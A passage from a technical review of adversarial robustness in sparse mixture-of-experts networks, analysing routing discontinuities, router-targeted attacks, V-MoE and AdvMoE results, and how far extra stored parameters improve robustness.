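Real attackers can change a layer's input only by changing pixels or words, so the earlier layers limit the directions in which they can move it. Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial changes may differ from random diffusion and leave them to future work.

### Smoothing the switch

Their remedy, SmoothSMoE, starts to include an expert before it reaches the top k. If an inactive expert's score is within ε of the k-th highest, the layer runs it too and multiplies its unnormalised weight by

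u / (u + (1 − u)⁵⁰)

where u rises from 0 at the bottom of this band to 1 at a tie. (Here ε is a gap between scores, not a distance between inputs.) By the time two experts tie, both have full weight, so they can exchange places without a jump.

This makes the layer continuous, but a small attack could still change its output a lot in the lowest tenth of the band, where most of the change in the multiplier happens. The multiplier is 0.39 when u = 0.05 and already 0.95 when u = 0.1.

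A wider band activates more experts, so the training loss includes a term that adjusts ε until the average number of active experts reaches a target. Tran Huu and colleagues set the target at k + 0.5. For k = 2, the experts use a quarter more computation than in ordinary top-2 routing, so the comparison no longer holds computation equal.

To show how smoothing affects jumps in the output, they moved an input across a boundary where the active experts change, using a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 32 experts, four of them active. In the original network, the difference in output stayed large however small the step. In a smoothed copy with identical weights, the difference shrank to zero as the step did. This demonstrates that the jumps exist and that smoothing removes them, but not how large a typical jump is, because they searched thousands of random inputs for boundaries with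 large jumps.

They also trained small language models with 16 experts on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on clean text and on text in which they had replaced a random 2.5% of the words with "AAA". The table shows the test perplexity, where lower is better. ReMoE is another continuous router, which replaces top-k selection with a ReLU function. They trained the annealed model with smoothing at first, then switched to ordinary top-2 routing for the rest of training and for testing.

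| Router | Clean text | Altered text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24.4% |
| ReMoE | 35.35 | 44.00 | 24.5% |
| SmoothSMoE, annealed to top-2 | 34.62 | 43.18 | 24.7% |
| SmoothSMoE, 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 | 24.7% |

SmoothSMoE lowers perplexity by 1.33 on the altered text and by 1.17 on clean text, so most of the gain comes from a better language model. Altering the text raises perplexity by about a quarter with every router. Tran Huu and colleagues call the altered text "attacked", but nobody chose the replacements to harm the model, so the test measures resistance to random corruption.

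Continuity doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. ReMoE is continuous but hardly improves on top-2 routing, while the annealed model is discontinuous again and still keeps about three quarters of SmoothSMoE's gain. These results better fit Tran Huu and colleagues' suggestion that running extra experts near the boundaries makes training easier.

Some of the gain could also come from running more experts. In a separate comparison on clean text, SmoothSMoE used an average of 4.5 active experts and reached a test perplexity of 33.30, against 33.88 for top-4 routing and 33.41 for top-5. The lead over top-5 is about as large as the variation between training runs, though it was clearer on the validation text. SmoothSMoE did about as well as top-5 routing with half an expert fewer on average. There is no such comparison on altered text.

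### Why gradient attacks can miss a switch

Inside a cell, where all inputs are routed to the same experts, the gradient that PGD follows reflects only those experts, so it can lead an attack away from a harmful switch to other experts.

Suppose an attacker can move a one-dimensional input x from 0 to anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a top-1 router switches from expert 1 to expert 2 at 0.3. Expert 1 gives the correct class a lead of 1 + 0.5x, while expert 2 gives it a lead of −1 and so predicts the wrong label. An attack that follows the gradient at 0 moves left and ends at −0.5, where the lead is still 0.75. The input therefore looks robust, even though moving it anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5 flips the label.

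Starting PGD from a random point would uncover this mistake one time in five. Random starts help much less in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random noise is an inefficient way to reach a boundary.

Even the gradient that passes through the router's probabilities comes only from the experts that are running. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026) call this lack of feedback "gradient blocking" in *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*. They describe it as a problem in training, where the router learns little about the routes it didn't take. An attack that uses the same gradients gets equally little information about those routes.

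When an attack misses switches between experts, a routed model looks more robust than it is, which could create or enlarge an apparent benefit from adding parameters. Stronger attacks find more switches. In the vision model of Puigcerver and colleagues, AutoPGD changed up to about half of the expert choices in one layer, while PGD changed about a fifth.

Although the final selection has no useful gradient, the scores behind it do, so an attacker can target them directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, did this with an adversarially trained video classifier that used top-1 routing. Plain PGD aimed at the router left robust accuracy above 42%. They then designed an attack that also maximised the change in the router's output relative to the change in the input and adjusted the step size for each video frame. This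 attack left robust accuracy nearly 20 points lower than PGD did. Steering each video to the expert that the router had scored lowest widened the gap to nearly 24 points.

The 24 points show that a router can look much safer than it is. They don't measure how much an ordinary attack on the whole model would overstate robustness, because all these attacks aimed only at the router. Wang, Liu and colleagues also combined the router's loss with the classification loss, since sending an input to a different expert causes an error only if that expert misclassifies it.

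An adaptive attack, one designed for the particular model, should work in a similar way. For a small model, the tester can force each possible set of experts to run, find the sets that give a wrong answer, and then push the router's scores towards one of them. Large models have too many combinations to test this way. If an image has 49 patches and the network has six expert layers, the router makes 294 choices per image. If each choice picks two of 32 experts, there are 496 possible pairs for each.

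The attack can instead calculate its gradients from a smooth mixture of all the experts, so that inactive experts also contribute. In a layer with 32 experts, this takes 16 times as much expert computation per step, which is practical in a test. The smooth mixture only guides the search, so the tester has to check every resulting input on the real model with hard routing.

Many restarts and a gradient-free method such as Square Attack would provide further checks. If the router adds random noise, the attack should average its gradients over several draws of the noise. If experts have limited capacity, the tester should keep the rest of the batch fixed, since other images could otherwise change the result.

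Puigcerver and colleagues tried one attack specific to routing. They added the load-balancing losses to the attack's objective to see whether an attacker could overload some experts and make them ignore tokens. This gave the attacker no significant advantage. But unbalanced routing isn't the same as harmful routing, so the test doesn't rule out an attack that searches for damaging switches between experts.

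### Making routers steadier

Other researchers train the router to change its choices less often. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, propose Pairwise Router Consistency. During training, they alter each image in two ways, for example by cropping or flipping it, and match up the patches that show the same part of the picture. They then add the loss

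‖S − I‖²

where S is a normalised table of how strongly each expert's probability in one version goes with each expert's probability in the other, and I is the identity matrix. The loss is small when matching patches get the same expert and different experts respond to different patches. The second condition matters because a router that gave every patch the same probabilities would be perfectly consistent but useless.

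Their earlier Japanese poster on the method, *摂動に対するスパース混合エキスパートモデルの頑健化* (2024), reports how often the two versions of a patch were sent to the same experts. Agreement on the top expert rose from 63.04% to 75.78%, and agreement on the top two experts, in either order, rose from 45.44% to 58.96%.

Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images improved too, from 75.23% to 75.92% with one active expert and from 75.84% to 76.27% with two. The consistent router with one expert was thus slightly more accurate than the ordinary router with two.

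These results are for ordinary changes to images, not adversarial ones. Even after the extra training, such changes switched the top expert for about a quarter of patches, and an attacker would look for those cases. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the remaining switches are harmless.

In 2026, Kada and colleagues published a teacher-guided method for another kind of instability, in which the router may keep sending the same image to different experts as its weights change during training. To reduce this, they attach a second router to a trained dense network and teach the main router to imitate its choices. With one active expert, accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 77.85% to 78.78% in their smallest model and from 82.63% to 83.34% in the next size up. These gains aren't evidence of adversarial robustness, because a router that is stable during training may still be sensitive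 to changes in its input.

Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, change how the router scores experts. An ordinary router's scores grow in proportion to the length of a token's representation, so an unusually long one can produce extreme scores. Their router first projects the token into a space of very few dimensions (two in one analysis). It then scores each expert mainly by the angle between the projected token and that expert's vector, and limits the influence of length. They report gains in the ordinary performance of a language model and an ImageNet classifier, not in resistance to attack.

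The limit on length doesn't by itself prevent small changes from turning the token towards another expert. Moving a projected token of length 1 sideways by 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same movement turns a projected token of length 0.1 by 45 degrees. An attacker with the gradient of the scores can look for the most damaging direction.

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that making routers robust helps the whole model, but that the routers may lose this robustness when training updates the experts.

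## Adding experts to a vision transformer at nearly constant computation

Only measuring trained models can show whether the benefit of smoother experts outweighs the harm from switching between them. Puigcerver and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They varied the number of experts in an image classifier from 2 to 32, always running two on each token, and also compared the 32-expert model with two dense networks.

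### The models and their cost

All the models are vision transformers. The smaller dense network, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and uses patches 32 pixels wide. The sparse network, V-MoE-B/32, is the same except that a set of experts replaces the feed-forward block in every second layer. The larger dense network, ViT-B++/32, has 18 layers and wider blocks. Puigcerver and colleagues added it to match the clean accuracy of the 32-expert model.

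They first trained every model on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images, for seven passes. An image there can have several correct labels, so they measured precision, the share of images for which the model's top-scoring label is one of the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet for 10,000 steps of 4,096 images, or about 32 passes. The training data and the number of steps were the same for every model.

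| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOPs per image | JFT precision | ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 102.1 million | 102.1 million | 8.9 billion | 39.3% | 80.7% |
| V-MoE, 2 experts | 130.5 million | 130.5 million | 12.1 billion | 40.5% | 81.1% |
| V-MoE, 4 experts | 187.1 million | 130.5 million | 12.2 billion | 41.4% | 81.3% |
| V-MoE, 8 experts | 300.5 million | 130.5 million | 12.2 billion | 42.7% | 82.0% |
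| V-MoE, 16 experts | 527.2 million | 130.5 million | 12.3 billion | 43.6% | 82.2% |
| V-MoE, 32 experts | 980.6 million | 130.6 million | 12.4 billion | 43.5% | 82.2% |
| ViT-B++/32 | 193.6 million | 193.6 million | 17.9 billion | 42.9% | 82.8% |

The FLOPs are for images of 224 by 224 pixels. On ImageNet, the models processed images of 384 by 384 pixels, which roughly triples the number of patches for every model.

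The 32-expert V-MoE uses 39% more computation than ViT-B/32, although the paper's main result is that the sparse model is more robust than a dense model "with the same computational cost". Most of the extra computation comes from running two experts where the dense network runs one block. The V-MoE also took about twice as long to train (54.9 processor-core days, against 27.6 for ViT-B/32), although it performed only 36% more arithmetic.

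The V-MoEs are much more closely matched to each other in computation. Going from 2 to 32 experts multiplies the total parameters by 7.5 but raises computation by only 2.5%. The baseline is the two-expert model, which uses all its parameters for every input.

The 32-expert model's clean precision on JFT is 4.2 points higher than ViT-B/32's. The two-expert model, which has most of the extra computation, is 1.2 points higher than ViT-B/32, and the idle parameters account for the other 3.0 points. On ImageNet, the 32-expert model leads by 1.5 points, of which the two-expert model accounts for 0.4 and the idle parameters for 1.1.

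### Results under attack

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked the models with 40 steps of PGD, under l-infinity limits from about 0.001 to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the lower limit is about a quarter of the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can store. Even changes this small do a lot of damage to networks without adversarial training. At a limit of 0.001, the precision of ViT-B/32 on JFT fell from 39.3% to 25.6%.

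The 32-expert V-MoE made fewer errors than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of limits on both JFT and ImageNet. The larger dense network roughly matched the V-MoE.

Among the V-MoEs, robustness on JFT improved as the number of experts rose to 16. The curves for 16 and 32 experts overlapped closely, and Puigcerver and colleagues attributed any difference between them to noise. On ImageNet, however, all the V-MoEs with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack.

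The JFT result is the best evidence in this experiment that idle parameters can improve robustness. Computation rose by less than 2% between 2 and 16 experts, so the added computation is unlikely to explain the improvement. The ImageNet result suggests that the benefit depends on the task, and that fine-tuning on a smaller and less varied dataset can remove most of it.

The attack was not strong. It started from the unaltered image, and each step was one fortieth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the edge of its allowed range only if all 40 steps pushed it in the same direction. To check the results, Puigcerver and colleagues ran 100 steps of AutoPGD. At a limit of 0.001, the precision of ViT-B/32 on JFT fell only from 25.6% under the first attack to 24.3%, and the ranking of the three main models stayed the same.

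But they report AutoPGD results only for the two dense networks and the V-MoE with 32 experts. The better-matched comparison, between V-MoEs with different numbers of experts, uses only PGD, the weaker attack. They also report no gradient-free attack, which could have found harmful switches between experts that PGD missed.

This matters most for the gap on ImageNet between models with two experts and models with more. With two experts and two active, the router always uses both, so its choice of experts can change abruptly only in the models with four or more. PGD may therefore have overestimated those models' robustness, which could explain some of the difference Puigcerver and colleagues found. It is less obvious how such an error would produce the steady improvement on JFT between 4 and 16 experts, but ruling it out would require a stronger attack.

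### Does robustness just follow clean accuracy?

On JFT, clean precision follows the same pattern as robustness, rising from 40.5% with two experts to 43.6% with 16 and then leveling off. The larger dense network has about the same clean accuracy and robustness as the 32-expert V-MoE, with only a fifth as many parameters. The simplest explanation for the robustness gain is that experts just make the model a better classifier.

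Some of the sparse model's lead under attack could come from its higher clean precision. At a limit of 0.001, PGD left ViT-B/32 with 65% of its clean precision. If the 32-expert V-MoE kept the same share, its precision would be 28.3%, 2.7 points above the dense network's. The V-MoE would have to exceed 28.3% to show any extra resistance to the attack. Puigcerver and colleagues published its results as curves and did not make this comparison, so their claim that it makes fewer errors under attack doesn't establish whether it has that extra resistance.

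The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well. Clean accuracy rises by 0.9 points between 4 and 16 experts, while accuracy under attack stays about the same. Puigcerver and colleagues describe a difference in robustness between 2 and 4 experts, where clean accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. If that difference is real, such a small rise in clean accuracy can't easily explain it.

However, these gaps are small enough to be noise. Puigcerver and colleagues gave no error bars, explaining that robust accuracy was "fairly stable" across settings. In *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a similar V-MoE on ImageNet eight times from the same pre-trained model, and its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 0.2 points between two single runs. This estimate leaves out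 differences between pre-training runs, which could add more variation, and it doesn't cover accuracy under attack.

Nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment exactly either, because Puigcerver and colleagues released their code but not the JFT images or the models trained on them.

### What a parameter buys

The table of models also shows how much clean accuracy each design gets for its extra parameters.

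| Change | Extra parameters | Extra FLOPs per image | JFT precision | ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 to ViT-B++/32 | 91.5 million | 9.0 billion | +3.6 points | +2.1 points |
| V-MoE, 2 to 16 experts | 396.7 million | 0.2 billion | +3.1 points | +1.1 points |
| V-MoE, 16 to 32 experts | 453.4 million | 0.1 billion | −0.1 points | no change |

On JFT, 100 million extra parameters add about 3.9 points in the dense design and 0.8 points in the sparse one with up to 16 experts. A parameter added to the sparse design thus gives about a fifth of the gain of one that the network uses on every token, but it adds almost no computation. Beyond 16 experts, adding more gives no measurable gain.

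The ratio of sparse to dense parameters needed for equal performance is similar under attack. On JFT, the 16- and 32-expert models are about equally robust and the larger dense network roughly matches them, so 194 million dense parameters give about as much robustness as 527 million sparse ones. The sparse model uses 31% less computation, but all 527 million parameters have to be stored even though each token uses a quarter of them, so whether it is the better choice depends on the price of memory.

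Total parameter count alone predicts robustness poorly in these experiments. Going from 16 to 32 experts reduces the lower bound set by the law of robustness by about a quarter, but robustness doesn't change. This is consistent with the bound, but it suggests that something else determines how robust these models are.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Puigcerver and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and the V-MoE on ImageNet images attacked with 10 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 80.7% to 48.3% for the dense network and from 82.2% to 50.2% for the V-MoE. Both drops were about 32 points, so the experts didn't noticeably reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

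In return, both models resisted larger changes much better than before. The V-MoE again made fewer errors than the dense network over a wide range of limits on the size of the change. This is evidence that experts are compatible with adversarial training, at least in a transformer already trained on hundreds of millions of images. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that ordinary adversarial training works less well on convolutional networks with experts.

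But the result is weak evidence about parameter count. Puigcerver and colleagues did not adversarially fine-tune the larger dense network, and they do not report doing so for the V-MoEs with fewer experts. The V-MoE used more computation and had better clean accuracy than the only model it was compared with, and either difference could explain its lead. Fine-tuning the 2-, 4- and 16-expert models in the same way would be more informative, because people who rely on a model's robustness would train it adversarially.

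### Attacks change the experts but do limited damage

To see whether attacks exploit the router, Puigcerver and colleagues compared the two experts chosen for each token before and after an attack. They divided the number of experts that appear in both pairs by the number that appear in either, averaged this ratio over all tokens, and subtracted the average from 1 to get a rate of routing changes. A token contributes 0.67 to this rate if the attack replaces one of its two experts and 1 if it replaces both.

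In the earliest expert layer, the rate reached nearly 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD. A rate of 0.5 means that between a half and three quarters of the tokens had at least one expert replaced. The choice of experts changed substantially in the other expert layers too. Adversarial fine-tuning generally made the choices more stable, although its training loss didn't directly penalize changes in them.

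Since the V-MoE still outperformed the dense network despite these changes, Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts give similar outputs for inputs near the boundary between them, in which case switching between experts adds little sensitivity. They argue that the experts can't be identical everywhere, because the V-MoE would then be no more accurate than a dense model.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how similar the experts' outputs were, and at least three other things could make the changes look harmless. A replaced expert may have had little influence. The V-MoE weights each expert by its probability among all 32, so two experts tied for second place each have a weight of at most one third, and possibly much less. The layer also adds the experts' output to its input, so much of the information bypasses the experts.

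Where the changes occur may also matter. Riquelme and colleagues, who designed the V-MoE, replaced the routers of a larger trained model with random ones to test whether routers only balance the load between similar experts. The results led them to try putting experts only near the end of the network, which worked very well. If early routing matters less than late routing, a high rate of changes in the earliest expert layer is not very alarming.

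Finally, the rate covers all the attacked images, including those the model got wrong, so most of the changes could have occurred in images where the attack succeeded. One could check this by measuring the rate separately for images the model still labels correctly. One could also rerun the attacked images with the experts chosen for their clean versions and see how many errors disappear.

Some independent evidence suggests that the router isn't the weakest part. Zhang and colleagues found that the experts in their mixtures were notably more vulnerable to attack than the router. However, the attacks on the V-MoE treated it as a single network and never tried to steer tokens towards a harmful expert. Wang and colleagues found that attacks designed to do this damaged their video classifiers much more than plain PGD did.

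Puigcerver and colleagues tried to overload some experts by including the load-balancing losses in the attack's objective. This failed, but unbalancing the router could have raised that objective only slightly. One balancing loss covers the router's probabilities and the other covers the number of tokens each expert receives. Each is the squared ratio of the standard deviation across experts to the mean. With 32 experts and two active, the first can reach 31 and the second about 15. They kept the weight of 0.005 from training, so even a complete collapse of one layer would add only about 0.23 to the objective. Making the model confidently wrong about an image can raise the classification loss by several times as much, so a proper test of the idea would have needed a larger weight.

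### Natural corruptions are a different test

Before these experiments, Allingham and colleagues had compared V-MoEs with dense vision transformers on images that were unusual or of poor quality. Nobody chooses such changes to fool a particular model, so the results don't measure how well a model resists an attacker. They are relevant here because the computation was better matched. In most sizes, the V-MoEs had experts in only two layers, and the versions below ran one of 32 experts per token.

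Allingham and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers often misclassified. Each pair in the table gives the dense model's accuracy first and the V-MoE's second. The model sizes are base (B), large (L) and huge (H), and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

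| Size | Extra FLOPs in V-MoE | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 5.6% | 81.4% / 83.1% | 62.0% / 65.3% | 13.0% / 17.5% |
| L/32 | 2.8% | 84.6% / 84.9% | 70.4% / 71.0% | 24.7% / 24.8% |
| L/16 | 2.6% | 86.6% / 87.1% | 73.3% / 74.8% | 39.1% / 42.0% |
| H/14 | 4.8% | 88.0% / 88.2% | 77.6% / 77.6% | 53.0% / 49.8% |

At size B/32, the experts raised accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C by 3.3 points. Higher clean accuracy would explain only about 1.3 of those points if both models kept the same share of their correct answers on corrupted images, so the experts seem to provide some further resistance to corruption. Running a second expert as well raised computation by another 15% but ImageNet-C accuracy by only 0.3 points. At this size, adding parameters therefore helped much more than adding computation.

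The advantage is much smaller at size L/32 and disappears on ImageNet-C at size H/14. On ImageNet-A, the largest V-MoE is 3.2 points worse than the dense model, about three times the standard error of the difference. Allingham and colleagues note that the V-MoE's advantage under such shifts becomes less consistent as the models grow.

The effect of adding experts also depends on the dataset. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the B/32 V-MoE made fewer errors than the dense model on clean images (1.14% against 1.38%) but more on corrupted ones (11.1% against 9.0%). The L/16 V-MoE made fewer errors than its dense counterpart on both. The full results are mixed, though most of the smaller models on ImageNet fit Puigcerver and colleagues' description of this earlier work as showing that experts are more robust to natural changes.

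The gains in clean accuracy also shrink with size in models trained on public data. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, added eight experts to the last layers of convolutional networks called ConvNeXt and trained them on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The rounded FLOP counts were identical with and without experts. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.5% in the smallest network and from 84.6% to 84.9% in the next, but fell from 85.8% to 85.7% in the largest. If experts increase robustness mainly by improving clean accuracy, we shouldn't expect them to make large models much more robust. The adversarial experiments were based on ViT-B/32, which is at the small end of the size range, where experts help most.

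### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of 2 to 32 experts under attack in a vision transformer. Pavlitska and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent, on convolutional networks. Most later studies of transformers compare routing methods with each other, so they don't show whether a network with experts is more robust than a dense one or whether adding experts helps.

Several of these studies test robustness to natural changes in images. *MomentumSMoE* (2024) compares ways of combining the experts' outputs in a small V-MoE on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and a set of drawings and other renditions. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* reports that its router raised accuracy by almost 4 points under one severe type of noise in ImageNet-C. Both studies suggest that a sparse model's design can affect its robustness even when the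 number of experts stays the same.

*Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) tests four ways of matching tokens with experts under three adversarial attacks on five image datasets. The standard way, in which each token picks its highest-scoring experts as in the V-MoE, did poorly under all three. The proposed method did best, averaging 46.2% accuracy under PGD, 43.3% under the one-step FGSM attack and 63.9% under an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

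PGD did less damage here than a single-step attack, although it should do at least as much under the same limit. Unless the two attacks had different limits, either PGD was poorly tuned or the gradients were misleading, and a better attack might change the ranking of the routers.

Stronger tests are practical for small models. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses AutoAttack to test a mixture of experts based on a small vision transformer, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. A similar test of models that differ only in their number of experts would need no private data and could include several training runs of each model.

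## Training routers and experts together against attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well on the V-MoE as on a dense transformer. But *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), by Yihua Zhang, Ruisi Cai and colleagues, reports that ordinary adversarial training left a convolutional network with experts less robust than a dense one with about a quarter of its parameters. When they trained the network with their own method, AdvMoE, it was more robust than the dense one.

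### Experts cut from a single network

Zhang, Cai and colleagues made experts by dividing up a network's existing layers, whereas most expert layers add new blocks next to an existing one. If a convolutional layer has C channels, each of its N experts is a fixed set of r·C of those channels. For each image, a router picks one expert per layer, and only that expert's channels run. The sequence of experts an image passes through is called its pathway. By default, N = 2 and r = 0.5, so each expert has half of the layer's channels, and the two experts barely overlap.

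A pathway with half the channels in every layer needs about a quarter of the full network's weights and arithmetic. In WRN-28-10, it uses about 9 million of the 36 million parameters, and the rest remain stored for use on other images.

The study compares four kinds of model:

| Model | Channels stored | Channels run on an image |
|---|---|---|
| Full dense | All | All |
| Small dense | Half | The same half every time |
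| Pruned | Half, selected from the full network | The same half every time |
| MoE | All | Half, chosen by the routers |

The small dense network is the baseline for measuring the effect of stored parameters, because it does nearly as much arithmetic as one MoE pathway but has no idle weights. Comparing the MoE with the full dense network instead shows how much robustness a network loses when it keeps its parameters but does about a quarter of the computation.

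The study's operation counts are half the FLOPs in the earlier tables (5.25 billion instead of 10.5 billion for WRN-28-10), evidently because a multiplication and an addition together count as one operation. This doesn't affect comparisons within the study.

### What ordinary adversarial training did

Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained the models with TRADES, attacking each training image with two steps of PGD, and tested them against 50 steps. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, the full dense version reached 50.13% robust accuracy and the small dense one 48.12%. The MoE reached 45.57%, although it had about four times as many parameters as the small dense network. It was also less accurate than the small network on clean images (78.84% against 80.18%), and its results varied more between runs.

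The MoE did worse than the small dense network in all 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, by 1.2 to 5.6 points.

The stored weights did help when there was no attacker. After ordinary training on clean images, the ResNet-18 MoE had 94.3% clean accuracy, between the small dense network's 93.7% and the full one's 95.2%. The problem appeared only when the routers and experts were trained together to resist attacks.

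### Separating the routers from the experts

Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested whether the routers or the experts were the weaker part by taking an MoE trained on clean images, freezing its experts and training only the routers against attacks. Its robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.64%. By comparison, the best fixed selection of channels that a pruning method found in a dense network reached 20.04%, and a small dense network trained against attacks reached 47.68%.

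The true figure may be lower than 37.64%, because the test used only PGD, which can miss harmful switches between experts. But even if 37.64% is accurate, the experiment shows that steadier routers aren't enough.

They then sorted the attacked images by whether the attack had changed which expert was selected in any layer and whether the final label was correct. The top row of the table follows directly from their figures. The bottom row depends on the assumption that overall robust accuracy was again 37.64%.

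| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Same experts in every layer | 31.7% | 44.5% |
| At least one expert changed | 5.9% | 17.8% |

About 70% of the errors happened on images whose pathway hadn't changed. The routers still chose the right experts for these images, but those experts were easy to fool. A similar breakdown of the errors would have helped to explain the V-MoE results.

Training the experts against attacks as well, starting from the robust routers, improved overall robustness but made the routers easier to mislead again. This makes sense because the best pathway for an image depends on what the experts do with it, so a router trained for the original experts may not suit the retrained ones.

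### How AdvMoE alternates

AdvMoE tries to keep the two parts adapted to each other. Write ψ for the experts' weights, φ for the routers' weights and L for the TRADES loss. The method is based on a nested problem:

minimise L(ψ, φ*(ψ)) over ψ, where φ*(ψ) is the φ that minimises L(ψ, φ)

In words, find the experts that work best once the routers have adapted to them. Solving the inner problem completely for every change in the experts would be far too slow, so AdvMoE approximates it by repeating these steps:

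1. Draw two separate batches of training images.
2. Hold the experts fixed. Attack the current network on one batch with PGD, and update the routers to lower the loss.
3. Hold the new routers fixed. Attack the updated network on the other batch, and update the experts.

The fresh attack in step 3 matters because the experts then train against changes that work on the new routers, not the old ones.

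With this procedure, the ResNet-18 MoE reached 51.83% robust accuracy under PGD. That is 6.3 points more than it reached with ordinary adversarial training, 3.7 more than the small dense network and 1.7 more than the full dense network.

Both levels of the nested formula minimise the same loss, so the best possible solution is also the best solution for training everything jointly. AdvMoE's advantage must therefore come from how it searches for a solution. Zhang, Cai and colleagues have no proof that the search converges, though in practice it did so within 100 passes through the data.

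Alternating also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, since each round includes two attacks and two updates. The small dense network didn't get this extra computation. If training computation scales with the operation counts, AdvMoE still needs less than the full dense network, because each pass through the MoE takes far fewer operations.

The two training methods also produced different routing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues measured how much each image's pathway overlapped with the pruned network's fixed selection of channels. Under AdvMoE, the overlap was smaller and varied more between images, which suggests that the routers used a wider range of pathways. The distribution of overlaps also shifted less under attack, but this is only indirect evidence of steadier routing, because many images could change pathways without changing the distribution.

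### The lead under AutoAttack

AutoAttack reduced AdvMoE's lead in every case Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested. The table shows the lead in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Over full dense, PGD | Over full dense, AutoAttack | Over small dense, PGD | Over small dense, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 3.71 | 2.89 |
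| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.98 | 0.76 | 5.07 | 1.75 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 2.52 | 1.34 |

The headline claim that AdvMoE improves on the full dense network by 1 to 4 points is based on PGD results. Under AutoAttack, its lead is less than a point in every comparison, and the smallest is 12 of 10,000 test images. It is safer to say that AdvMoE matches the full dense network with much less computation.

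Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the wide network's robust accuracy by 9.8 points in the AdvMoE version, but by only about 6.6 points in the two dense versions. PGD evidently missed more successful attacks on the AdvMoE version. Routing alone doesn't explain this, since the MoE with ordinary adversarial training lost only 5.6 points.

AdvMoE still outperforms the small dense network under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. In the wide network its lead is 1.75 points, but higher clean accuracy could explain much of that. The AdvMoE version labels 84.32% of clean images correctly, against 82.24% for the small dense one. If both kept the same share of their correct answers under AutoAttack, that difference would account for 1.1 of the 1.75 points.

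ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gives the best evidence, because AdvMoE and the small dense network have nearly the same clean accuracy (80.15% and 80.18%) and operation counts (0.15 and 0.14 billion). Under AutoAttack, AdvMoE is 2.9 points more accurate. In this case, storing more weights does seem to improve robustness at low computation, but only with training suited to routing. With ordinary adversarial training, the same architecture is 1.8 points less accurate than the small dense network under AutoAttack.

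Training with two attack steps is a weak setting, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with ten steps. Under AutoAttack, their mixture-of-experts network then beat the small dense network by 2.65 points for ResNet-18 and 2.04 points for WRN-28-10. Its lead over the full dense network fell to 0.15 and 0.24 points, respectively.

### Where the computation doesn't match

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the match in computation is unusually close. The MoE versions of other networks use noticeably more computation than their small dense baselines. Zhang, Cai and colleagues attribute the excess to the routers and call it minor. The next table shows several cases, with AdvMoE's lead under PGD in percentage points. VGG-16 has no residual connections, and in DenseNet each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

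| Network and dataset | Billion operations, MoE / small dense | Lead over small dense | Lead over full dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.75 / 1.31 | 5.07 | 3.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 4.10 | 3.63 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 1.90 | −4.55 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.63 | −1.16 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.67 / 0.48 | 2.13 | −1.32 |
| WRN-28-10, ImageNet | 5.15 / 4.04 | 5.10 | 1.69 |

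The wide MoE uses 34% more computation than the small dense network on CIFAR-10, and the VGG-16 MoE uses about 70% more. Going from the small to the full dense WRN-28-10 quadruples computation but adds only one point under AutoAttack. At that rate, 34% more computation would add about 0.2 points, a small part of AdvMoE's 1.75-point lead. This estimate probably overstates the effect of computation, because the full network also has four times as many parameters.

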